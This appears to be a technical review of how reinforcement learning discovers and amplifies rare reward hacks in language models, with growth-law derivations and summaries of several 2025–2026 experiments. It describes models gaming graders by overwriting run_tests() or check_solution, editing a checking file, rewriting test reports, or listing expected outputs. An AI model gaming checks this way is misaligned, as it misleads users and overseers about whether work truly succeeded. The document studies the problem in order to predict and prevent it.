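When many exercises share a grader, a simple exploit such as replacing check_solution also has the advantage that the same few lines work on all of them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training environments with three loopholes that work regardless of the problem. A program could make every comparison succeed, stop before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report.

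A rare exploit is also easier to find when it works on many exercises. Suppose the starting model replaces the test function once in 10,000 programs, and the company samples 16 programs for each of its 1,000 exercises. One pass produces 16,000 programs and, on average, 1.6 instances of the exploit. An exploit with the same rate that works on only one exercise has 16 chances per pass and appears 0.0016 times on average.

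The results of Khalifa and colleagues partly fit this account. One of their models reached a hacking rate of 96%, and in over 99.9% of its hacks it disabled the check, an edit that works for every puzzle. But that model had seen hacks during fine-tuning, which may have taught it this method. A smaller model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone never changed the check. Instead, it wrote an expression it could calculate and changed the puzzle's target to match. The new target differs between puzzles, but the same short rule produces it each time. Only two of the eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to hack, so training isn't guaranteed to find an exploit even when it works across puzzles.

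Sharing matters less when the loopholes differ. EleutherAI gave each type of exploit its own grader, so no single trick worked everywhere. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack in this setting unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that these models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another, but the variety of graders may also have contributed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that its model learned many different hacks suited to particular contexts. Such a policy is more complicated than one that always replaces the test function, so simplicity bias gives less reason to expect it.

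### Simple in which language?

All of this assumes that we can say which of two policies is simpler, and the answer depends on the language of description. In a language with a built-in median command, the honest solution to the median exercise is a single word. The usual reply is a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. For any two general-purpose languages U and V,

K_U(f) ≤ K_V(f) + c

where c is the length of a program that translates V into U. Since c does not depend on f, changing the language can shift description lengths only by a limited amount.

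But that constant can be large compared with the length of a short exploit. Alaskandarani and Dingle note that the choice of machine matters most for outputs of low complexity, and a test that always passes is only a few lines long. Carlsmith also doubts that the constant is always safe to ignore, and does not assume that simplicity is an objective property that every measure tracks.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to make a related objection to claims about what is probable. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random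 inside the circle. The question has no single answer until we specify how to choose the chord. Base rates in reinforcement learning don't have this problem, because training samples programs from the policy. The choice of language doesn't change how often the starting model writes an exploit or how much reward the grader gives it.

Large differences in simplicity remain when we switch between ordinary programming languages. A language that made a thousand honest solutions shorter than one replacement function would need the methods for solving them built in, and a program translating it into an ordinary language would have to contain those methods. A pretrained model is something like such a language, since it has already learned many of them. We can measure description length in the model's own terms by giving a behaviour with probability p a length of −log₂ p bits. By this measure, a behaviour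 has a long description exactly when it is rare, as in Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity", and the protective argument becomes a claim about base rates.

Whether the exploit or the honest solution is simpler, as measured by the model's own probabilities, depends on how hard the exercise is. If the model replaces the test function once in 10,000 programs, the exploit takes about 13 bits to specify. For an exercise that the model solves half the time, the honest solution takes 1 bit, so it is simpler than the exploit. For an exercise that the model solves once in a billion attempts, the honest solution takes about 30 bits, so the exploit is simpler.

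## How reinforcement learning finds a rare behaviour and makes it common

Training can reward an exploit only after the policy has written it at least once. An exploit's rarity therefore affects both how long the policy takes to first write it and how long training then takes to make it common. A simplified version of the coding task shows how both times depend on the exploit's base rate, p. Suppose that replacing check_solution earns a reward of 1, every other program earns 0, and the policy behaves the same way on every exercise. Then p is the only property of the starting model that affects either time.

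These derivations are idealised. Their numerical examples use p = 0.0009, the rate at which a small model in *Steering RL Training* hacked or tried to hack its tests before training.

### The wait for the first example

One rollout misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, so N independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. This gives

chance of at least one exploit in N rollouts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

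With p = 0.0009 and 256 rollouts per training step, the exploit has about a 21% chance of appearing at least once in each step. It takes about five steps on average to first appear, and has a 95% chance of appearing within 13. The table repeats the calculation for rarer exploits.

| Base rate p | Chance per step of 256 | Average wait | Chance within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 21% | 5 steps | almost 100% |
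| 0.00001 | 0.26% | 391 steps | 40% |
| 10^−9 | 0.000026% | 3.9 million steps | 0.005% |

If an exploit appears in each rollout with probability p, the chance of finding it at least once in N rollouts is close to Np as long as Np is small, so an exploit ten times rarer takes ten times as many rollouts to find. A run of N rollouts will probably find the exploit if p is well above 1/N and probably miss it if p is well below 1/N. Even the 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote during training would have had only about a 0.5% chance of including a one-in-a-billion exploit.

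The formula assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every exercise, and an uneven spread delays discovery somewhat. Suppose the model uses the exploit in 9% of its programs for ten of the 1,000 exercises and never for the others, so the average is still 0.0009. If each step draws 16 exercises at random and samples 16 programs for each, the chance that the exploit appears at least once in a step falls from 21% to about 12%, because most steps include none of the ten. When a step does include one of them, though, the exploit often appears more than once.

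### Why log-odds are the natural scale

After the first sighting, the question is how fast p grows. It's easier to follow the exploit's log-odds:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds z is about −7.0 at p = 0.0009, 0 at p = 0.5 and about 2.9 at p = 0.95. An exploit with a base rate of one in a billion starts at z = −20.7, which is only about three times as far from z = 0 as an exploit that starts at p = 0.0009.

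Log-odds also fit the way language models work. A network gives each option a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Training changes the scores, and z is a difference between scores. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the same scale in a simulator that predicts when reward hacking will take over a training run. The simulator keeps each exercise's initial log-odds fixed and adds an offset that grows or shrinks with the rewards. The paper defines the median onset as the first step at which half the rollouts are hacks, and the simulator's predictions of it were off by 11.3% on average.

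A change in z affects p most when p is near 50%. The exact relationship is

rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × rate of change of z

The remaining question is how fast z rises, and this depends on the training method.

### Three growth laws

The simplest possibility is that z rises by the same amount, c, in every update. Each update then multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the time to reach 50% is

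ln((1 − p) / p) / c ≈ ln(1/p) / c

An exploit that is ten times rarer needs only 2.3/c more updates. Rejection sampling is one method that behaves this way. The trainer draws programs until some pass, then trains only on those, so each update contains the exploit, however rare it is. But finding a passing program takes about 1/p rollouts, so the early updates require many rollouts, and the total number of rollouts is again roughly proportional to 1/p.

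The plain policy gradient, the most basic reinforcement learning method, takes a fixed number of rollouts per update. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write its average effect on the score of an option a as

change in score = η × π(a) × (reward of a − average reward)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and π(a) is the option's current probability. That probability appears because the policy can learn from an option only when it samples it. For the exploit, π(a) is p, the reward is 1, and the average reward is p, so the score rises by ηp(1 − p). The scores of the other programs fall slightly, which at most doubles the rise in z. Leaving out that factor and measuring time in units of 1/η, z rises at a rate of p(1 − p), and for small p

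rate of change of p ≈ p²

So 1/p falls by one per unit of time, and the time to dominance is about the initial value of 1/p. An exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes ten times as long to become dominant, even after the policy has discovered it.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation in a very large group is √(p(1 − p)), so z rises at a rate of p(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)). For small p this gives

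rate of change of p ≈ p^(3/2)

Now 1/√p falls at a constant rate of one half, so an exploit with starting probability p₀ becomes dominant after about 2/√p₀. One that starts out ten times rarer takes a little over three times as long.

The next table shows the time to reach 50%, calculated from the full equations rather than the approximations for small p. In practice, each column has its own unit of time, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

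| Base rate p | Constant rise in z | GRPO, very large groups | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 7.0 | 67 | 1,124 |
| 0.00009 | 9.3 | 211 | 11,129 |
| 10^−9 | 20.7 | 63,246 | 1 billion |

The laws also produce differently shaped curves. Under a constant rise in z, early doublings of p all take the same time. Under the plain policy gradient, each early doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first doubling, from 0.09% to 0.18%, takes about half the total time. The hacking rate would therefore barely change for most of the run and then rise suddenly. The effect is milder with very large GRPO groups, where p takes about half the total time to quadruple from its starting value.

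### Published versions of these laws

The three laws correspond to three objectives that Davis and Recht derive for rewards of 0 and 1 in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). They show that many training methods for language models perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of p, the probability of success. The function is p itself for the plain method, ln p for rejection sampling, and 2 arcsin √p for GRPO with very large groups. The slopes of these functions with respect to z are p(1 − p), 1 − p and √(p(1 − p)), which are the growth rates used above. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also proves the arcsine result. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the factors p(1 − p) and √(p(1 − p)) directly from the updates. The first factor is for RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group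 without dividing by the standard deviation.

The analysis closest to the growth laws is *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026). They consider an ideal update that multiplies the probability of every answer by an exponential function of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If we count only updates, RLOO follows the logarithmic law in this model. GRPO is faster still, reaching a success rate of 100% within a fixed number of updates however rare success was at first.

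That result assumes groups of unlimited size, in which even the rarest success always appears. Heckel and colleagues also account for the rollouts needed to see a success, by weighting time spent at a success rate p by 1/p. By this measure, RLOO takes time proportional to 1/p and GRPO takes time proportional to 1/√p. A weighting they call Linear-R, which divides each advantage by the success rate instead of the standard deviation, takes time proportional to ln(1/p). The same three laws appear in a different model of the update, but which method follows which law depends on whether we count updates or rollouts.

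### A lone success in a group of sixteen

Real GRPO groups are far too small for the 1/√p law to hold at low base rates. Suppose that one program in a group of G uses the exploit and the other G − 1 earn nothing. The average reward is 1/G, and the standard deviation is

√((1/G) × (1 − 1/G)) = √(G − 1) / G

The exploit's advantage is therefore

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1) / G) = √(G − 1)

When one program in a group of G = 16 succeeds, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, while each failed program gets about −0.26. *SPPO* (2026) gives the general formula for a successful program, √((1 − p̂)/p̂), where p̂ is the share of successes in the group. It also notes that some versions use a slightly different standard deviation, which would lower 3.9 to 3.75.

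The lone exploit therefore has a strong effect on the update. Its advantage is 3.9, whereas in the earlier example, where three honest programs passed alongside the hack, each of the four got only 1.7. An advantage of 3.9 is the maximum for a group of 16, because a group with any success has a success share of at least 1/16. If GRPO used the true success rate of 0.0009, the advantage would be 33. The 1/√p law depends on advantages of that size, so it requires groups large enough to contain several exploits each, which at this base rate would mean thousands of programs per exercise.

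About 98.6% of the groups of 16 would contain no exploit at all. As noted earlier, the policy learns nothing from such a group. The other 1.4% nearly always contain exactly one success, and each of these raises z by the same amount, η√(G − 1)/G. For small p, a group contains a success with probability of about Gp, so the average rise per group is

Gp × η√(G − 1)/G = ηp√(G − 1)

This is proportional to p, as in the plain policy gradient, so the time to dominance again follows the 1/p law. Training is √(G − 1) times faster than with the plain method. For p = 0.0009 and G = 16, the time to dominance is roughly 290 units, compared with 67 for very large groups and 1,124 for the plain method.

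Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups gives the same result. When p is small, its largest term is √(G − 1)/G × (1 − (1 − p)^G), if we ignore a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second factor is the discovery formula for a single group. So after first finding the exploit, the policy has to keep finding it, and how often it does so limits how fast training can reinforce it.

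The 1/p law follows from adding up the waits between sightings. Suppose the exploit starts with probability p, and each sighting doubles that probability. The first sighting takes 1/p rollouts on average, the second 1/(2p), the third 1/(4p), and so on. The waits add up to less than 2/p, which is 2,222 rollouts at p = 0.0009, or about nine steps of 256 rollouts each. If each sighting raises the probability by only 10%, the total is about 11/p, or 48 steps. The learning rate changes the multiplier, but the total stays proportional to 1/p.

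Larger groups should therefore speed up a takeover, because they give the policy more chances to find the exploit and give a lone success a larger advantage. With 64 rollouts per exercise instead of 16, a step of 16 exercises has 1,024 rollouts, and the chance that at least one uses the exploit rises from 21% to 60%. The advantage of a lone success rises from 3.9 to 7.9. Deng and colleagues trained models with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per exercise and found that more rollouts can bring earlier onset, which they attribute to discovery. They also found that the initial hacking rate did not determine onset on its own, so p is only one of the factors in a real run.

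Other weightings can give a lone success even more influence. Under Linear-R, one success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 15. Each failure gets −1 even when the whole group fails, so a group with no success still changes the policy, but only by discouraging the sampled answers. Heckel and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that it initially solved about 2.5% of the time. It reached about 80% accuracy with weightings of this kind, compared with 74% with GRPO. A developer might reasonably adopt one to help a model with difficult exercises. With a faulty grader, it would presumably also make a rare exploit common sooner, because the update reinforces an exploit that passes the grader in the same way as a correct solution.

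### When other programs also earn reward

So far, only the exploit has earned any reward. But honest programs that pass the tests also earn the full reward, and the policy may write them far more often. As they become more common, the average reward rises towards 1 and the exploit's advantage shrinks towards zero. Each honest success can also lower the exploit's probability before the policy samples the exploit again.

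Competition from other options can greatly slow the learning of even the best one. Mei and colleagues worked through a case with three options, worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it came close to the best option within about 100 updates. When the best option started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy first moved towards the second-best and took more than 7,000 updates to escape. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this a gravity well and adds that the best option's probability may fall for a time.

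If an honest strategy already earns most of the available reward, it can hold back a rare exploit in the same way. This protection is weakest on exercises the model almost never solves. Deng and colleagues found that presenting easy exercises first led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did. They suggest this may be because the difficult exercises then come together late in training, when few correct programs compete with hacks the policy has already discovered.

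Tasks with several dependent steps can take longer to learn than the 1/p law predicts. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs tasks in which the best action's score keeps falling until the policy has learned what to do in other situations. For an exploit that works only if every step is right, p is the probability of the complete sequence, and the policy may also learn to avoid some of the steps before it completes the sequence for the first time.

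### What the KL penalty allows

We might expect the KL penalty to offer the best protection against rare exploits. Suppose that its coefficient is β and that the trained policy uses the exploit with probability q. Its average reward minus the penalty is

q − β × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence, which is zero when q = p and grows as the two probabilities separate. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

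ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

So the penalty lets the exploit's log-odds rise by 1/β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the general version. For an output x with reward r(x), the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where π₀(x) is the starting probability and Z rescales the total to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical. This formula is the basis of the comparison with Bayesian inference mentioned earlier.

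The table applies it to a common and a very rare exploit.

| β | Final share if p = 0.0009 | Final share if p = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | more than 99.99% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.000015% |
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.0000003% |

A small change in β can decide the outcome. For p = 0.0009, the exploit's final share passes 50% when β drops below about 0.14. This threshold falls slowly as the exploit becomes rarer, because the penalty for always using the exploit is β ln(1/p), which grows only logarithmically. The penalty is 7.0β for p = 0.0009 and 20.7β for p of one in a billion. An extra reward of just 2.3β offsets each tenfold drop in p. At β = 0.04, that is less than a tenth of the reward for passing the tests.

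Developers often use a small penalty coefficient β, such as DeepSeekMath's 0.04 or the 0.001 that Deng and colleagues mostly used. At 0.04, the best policy would use even the one-in-a-billion exploit almost every time, but a training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would almost certainly never sample it. At these settings, the policy doesn't learn such a rare exploit because it never finds it. The penalty itself would prevent the exploit only if β were large relative to the reward.

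Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers did, weakens the penalty further, because the policy is then compared with a more recent version of itself. If β = 1 and the policy reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty before each replacement, the exploit's log-odds rise by 1 each time. Its probability would rise from 0.09% to 0.24% by the first replacement and to 73% by the eighth.

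GRPO also weakens the penalty by dividing advantages by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses this case for very large groups. Ignoring a small stabilising constant, the allowed rise in log-odds becomes 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), where p is now the current success rate. The square root never exceeds one half, so the rise is at least twice as large as with raw rewards, and it is largest when success is rarest. With β = 1 and a base rate of 0.0009, the raw-reward formula gives an exploit rate of 0.24%, while Mroueh's gives nearly 100% after a single round of optimisation. Groups of 16 can't produce such a large increase, because a lone success in a group that size gets an advantage of only 3.9. Even so, the raw-reward figures in the table may overstate the protection that a given β provides in GRPO.

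Mroueh also proves that the success rate at any stable end point is higher than in the starting model, provided the starting rate is above zero. If the starting rate is zero, it stays at zero. In an experiment with a small model and β = 0.1, average accuracy on school-level maths problems rose from 21% to 37.5%, but accuracy hardly changed on problems with a measured starting rate of zero.

The penalty is more useful when honest programs earn the same reward as the exploit. The exponential factor is then the same for both, so the best policy keeps them in their original proportions. If the starting model solves an exercise 20% of the time and hacks it 0.09% of the time, the exploit's share ends at no more than about 0.45%, however small β is. If the model instead solves the exercise only once in a billion attempts, nearly all the probability goes to the exploit. Korbak and colleagues point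 out that without any penalty, the objective puts all the probability on the outputs with the highest reward. It doesn't distinguish honest programs from hacks that score the same.

### How supervised training differs

The same calculation for supervised learning gives a very different result. Suppose that a share s of the stored programs use the exploit. Training raises the average log-probability of the stored programs:

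s × ln p + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to z is s − p. While p is far below s, z rises at a nearly constant rate, so even a very rare behaviour quickly becomes more common if the data include it. z stops rising when p reaches s, so if 1% of the stored programs use the exploit, an ideal learner ends up using it 1% of the time. If none do, the slope is −p and the exploit becomes rarer.

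In supervised training, an example's weight depends on its fixed share of the data. In reinforcement learning, an exploit's share is p, the probability that the model produces it, so every increase in p gives the next update more exploits to reinforce.

Rejection sampling connects the two cases, because it applies supervised updates to the policy's own programs. If only the exploit passes, it makes up all the training data, even if it was one program in a million before filtering. If a fraction p of the sampled programs use the exploit and a fraction h are honest programs that pass, the exploit's share of the data is p/(p + h). That share can change with every batch, so it no longer limits how common the exploit can become.

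### Ways to raise the base rate

Developers often encourage a policy to try unusual things. They can add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for trying something unfamiliar or keeping several options open, whatever score the grader gives. One common kind rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Mei and colleagues proved that adding an entropy term to the plain policy gradient makes the remaining error relative to the training target shrink exponentially, rather than in proportion to 1/t after t updates. However, the bonus also changes the target, because it rewards the policy for keeping some probability on inferior options.

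An exploration bonus can raise p before the grader has rewarded any exploit, but it doesn't target exploits specifically. In a task with an enormous number of possible programs, most of the added variety may be programs that fail.

Sampling temperature is a more direct control. The sampler divides each token's score by the temperature, T, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so temperatures above 1 make rare tokens more likely and temperatures below 1 make them less likely. For example, if the exploit depends on a single choice between two tokens, and the model gives the token that leads to the exploit a probability of 0.09% at T = 1, that probability rises to about 0.9% at T = 1.5. It falls to about 0.0045% at T = 0.7, the value that Deng and colleagues used. A complete program involves many such choices, so the effect on its total probability can be larger or smaller.

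Deng and colleagues also set top-p, a sampling setting, to 0.95, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A token outside that set cannot appear, even if the model gives it some probability. Discovery therefore depends on a behaviour's base rate under the sampling settings used in training.

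## Experiments on how rare a loophole can be and still be learned

The growth laws assume that only the exploit earns reward and that the policy behaves the same way on every exercise. Neither assumption holds in a real training run, so several research teams have measured how long rare exploits take to spread. In the four most relevant sets of experiments, from 2025 and 2026, the reported starting rates are mostly between 0.1% and 10%.

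### Replacing the tests

The closest match to the coding task is *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 experiment by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter language model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The grader called a function named run_tests(), which a program could replace by defining its own version. The prompt included the function's name but no mention that the model could replace it. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting.

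Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its programs. Wong and colleagues ran GRPO for 200 steps, sampling 16 programs for each of 16 problems at every step. They counted a run as hacked once a single step contained more hacks than correct programs, and every run with the loophole reached that point after about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, even though the researchers had changed the name of the test function. In another 14% of cases, the models solved the problem but also wrote their own test function. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

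The first hack takes about five steps to appear on average at this base rate and batch size, as calculated earlier, so most of those 80 to 100 steps went to amplifying the exploit. If every sighting raised the exploit's probability by the same percentage, a takeover at around step 90 would imply a rise of about 5% per sighting.

The 0.09% includes failed attempts, so the rate of rewarded hacks may have been lower. If it was a third as high, the first rewarded hack would have taken about 14 steps on average to appear, and amplification would still have taken most of the time.

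The policy could also learn to write a test function before it ever used one to cheat, because a program that solved the problem and also defined run_tests() earned full reward. The results of one countermeasure in the study fit this account. Wong and colleagues used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack from the training updates and expected hacking to disappear, but it rose to 0.9%, and attempts to overwrite the tests persisted and grew. When they penalised detected hacks instead of removing them, the hacking rate stayed at about 0%.

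These runs show that an exploit with a frequency of roughly one in a thousand can take over a short training run. The runs don't show that it usually will, because the researchers designed the environment to produce hacking. They dropped problems the model already solved every time, and found that hacking appeared in a reasonable number of steps only if the remaining problems were hard enough. They also did a single run with a prompt that explained how the test function worked, which ended with a hacking rate of about 21%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later version of the study, lists variability between training runs among the main difficulties.

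### Rewarding a secret word

The overwritten-tests experiment had one loophole and one base rate, so it can't show how the time to takeover depends on rarity. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, which sells training services, varied the base rate by varying the exploit. It asked Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

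The table gives the number of steps until half the stories contained the word. The last three columns are predictions from the growth laws, each scaled to match the result for "forgotten".

| Secret word | Base rate | Measured steps | Constant rise in log-odds | GRPO, very large groups | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
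| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. A sixth word, "whisper", was already in 84% of the stories before training.

None of the laws fits the whole column. A constant rise in log-odds predicts the result for "midnight" almost exactly, but it predicts much too fast a rise for the three rarer words, whose results are closer to the prediction for very large GRPO groups. The plain policy gradient predicts far too slow a rise for every word. This mixture is plausible because every update can raise a word's log-odds by a similar amount when most groups of stories contain it. Growth is slower for a rare word because many groups contain no example of it and contribute nothing.

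In Prime Intellect's results, each halving of the base rate added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean". The relationship therefore appears to steepen at lower base rates, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening below 1%.

The lowest base rates are very uncertain. The percentages match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 in a sample of 640 stories. If "Tuesday" appeared in one story out of 640, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%, which also covers the estimates for "ocean" and "copper". We can be fairly confident that the three rarest words took longer than "midnight", but we can't tell from these data what curve they follow.

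Besides rarity, the words also differed in how easily they fit into a forest story. "Copper" can describe a key or the colour of leaves, and rewarding it left the rest of the vocabulary almost unchanged. To include "Tuesday", the model began to write a different kind of story. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. "Tuesday" may therefore have taken longer to learn partly because so much else had to change.

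Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that hacks have no rarity floor and that any word with a nonzero probability will eventually be amplified. The data don't support a claim that broad. Each run produced 12,800 stories, so a word with a base rate of 0.16% would appear about 20 times even if training had no effect. A word with a base rate of one in a million would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing at all. The claim may well be true of an unlimited run, but a developer who wants to predict the result of 100 steps needs to know the practical floor, and every word in the experiment was common enough to be above it.

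### When honest work stops earning more

The same company varied how much the policy could gain from doing its task properly. In these runs the model wrote short texts under explicit instructions, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences, and the secret word was "silver". The total reward was

reward = (1 − w) × score for following the instructions + w × (1 if the text contains "silver", otherwise 0)

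where w is the weight of the secret reward. Prime Intellect changed how the instruction score worked and left the secret reward alone.

| Instruction score | How it behaved in training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the text passes every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text passes any check | 1 from the start | 51 |
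| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the honest task was either hopeless or already solved. In both cases, every text in a group tends to get the same instruction score. When that happens, subtracting the group's average cancels the score, and only the secret reward distinguishes one text from another. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the secret reward's weight, w, so a tiny reward has the same effect as a large one. When the texts differ in how well they follow the instructions, most of the advantage depends on that difference, and "silver" has less influence on the update.

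The result for the hopeless task supports the earlier point that an exploit faces the least competition from honest solutions on exercises the model almost never solves. It is also consistent with the overwritten-tests experiment, which needed hard problems.

Adding a rule can make matters worse for the same reason. When the instructions forbade the letter v, the policy used "silver" even more, although the word contains a v. Many ordinary words do too, so the rule limited how high the honest score could climb and left the secret reward as the easiest thing to improve. Telling the model in the prompt not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired, with "silver" taking off at step 41 instead of step 64. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made related words more likely, which would mean the warning raised the base rate of "silver" instead of lowering it. A model with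 3 billion parameters showed a smaller effect in the same direction, with takeoff at step 53 instead of 66. The company gives a single figure for each setting, so differences of a few steps may be chance.

A secret word is an easy exploit to study because a program can detect it perfectly, but unlike tampering with tests, it doesn't conflict with the task, since a text can contain "silver" and still follow every instruction. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences that are closer to the flaws of real graders. One language model scored the answers for quality, and another added a bonus whenever it found a planted feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout, or self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, pairing each of four features with each of two sets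 of tasks.

Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues defined onset as the point where the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They traced much of the variation in onset to whether the feature was associated with successful answers early in training. In the two slowest settings, the odds that an answer contained the feature were about half as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones. In the three fastest, the odds were about equal. A feature that mostly occurs in bad answers becomes rarer each time training discourages those answers, so two exploits with the same base rate can differ greatly in how likely they are to be learned. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that in the two settings where no hacking appeared, the features were too rare for the policy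 to find in the time available.

### The same loophole in 325 runs

Deng and colleagues returned to the overwritten tests in October 2026, with enough runs to separate the effect of the base rate from that of other factors. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, in 325 runs that produced more than 19.3 million rollouts. Most runs used the 992 LeetCode problems and the run_tests() loophole. Twenty used a second loophole, in which a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the problem. They dated the onset of hacking to when hacks reached half of all rollouts, a stricter threshold than hacks outnumbering correct programs.

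The base rate alone did not determine onset. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach 50%. Onset also varied among runs with the same starting model, and therefore the same base rate. Easy-first ordering and more rollouts per problem could bring it forward, while four orderings designed to delay hacking postponed it by 96.6% on average relative to four ordinary ones. The policies in the delayed runs also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset.

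The simulator that Deng and colleagues built to predict onset never runs a language model. It keeps three probabilities for each problem, namely that a rollout is correct, is a hack, or is something else. The initial values come from up to 1,024 rollouts per problem before training. The simulator then repeats these steps:

1. It picks the problems that the real run would use next and draws simulated rollouts from their probabilities.
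2. It weights each rollout as GRPO would.
3. It uses the weighted results to shift the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, for every problem in the collection.

The third step includes problems outside the current batch, because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The simulator estimates the strength of this effect from a few real runs.

In the overwritten-tests experiment, training runs for 200 steps of 16 problems, so each of the 992 problems comes up about three times and gets roughly 52 rollouts. At a base rate of 0.09%, a problem has less than a 5% chance of producing a hack in that many rollouts. If hacking spread only within each problem, more than 95% of the problems would never produce one. A hacking rate of 79% on new problems therefore requires the policy to carry the exploit from the few problems where it first appeared to the rest.

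The cross-prompt effect can also favour a rare exploit over a common one. With the second loophole, many of the programs that passed only the printed examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually dominated, probably because listing outputs works on any problem with printed examples, while a particular wrong algorithm helps on only one.

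Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight training recipes. The average error was 11.3%, as mentioned earlier. The error was zero for one recipe, which used a lower learning rate, probably because the median run never reached 50%. The researchers recorded such runs as reaching onset at the final step, which makes them easy to predict. The average error over the other seven recipes was 12.9%.

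For comparison, predicting the median of five real runs from five other real runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5%. The simulator did better partly because it could average over 100 simulated runs, whereas the median of five is noisy. So even a developer who knows the base rate, the problems and all the settings can't say precisely when hacking will start in a particular run.

The simulator's accuracy doesn't extend to exploits that the initial sample missed. When a problem's initial rollouts contain no hacks, the simulator assumes a small positive base rate for that problem to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. All the tests also used the same pool of problems and two models from one family.

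### Puzzles with an editable check

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle whose checking file the model can edit. They used 8 rollouts per puzzle and made five passes over about 4,000 puzzles. Only two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six became better at solving the puzzles.

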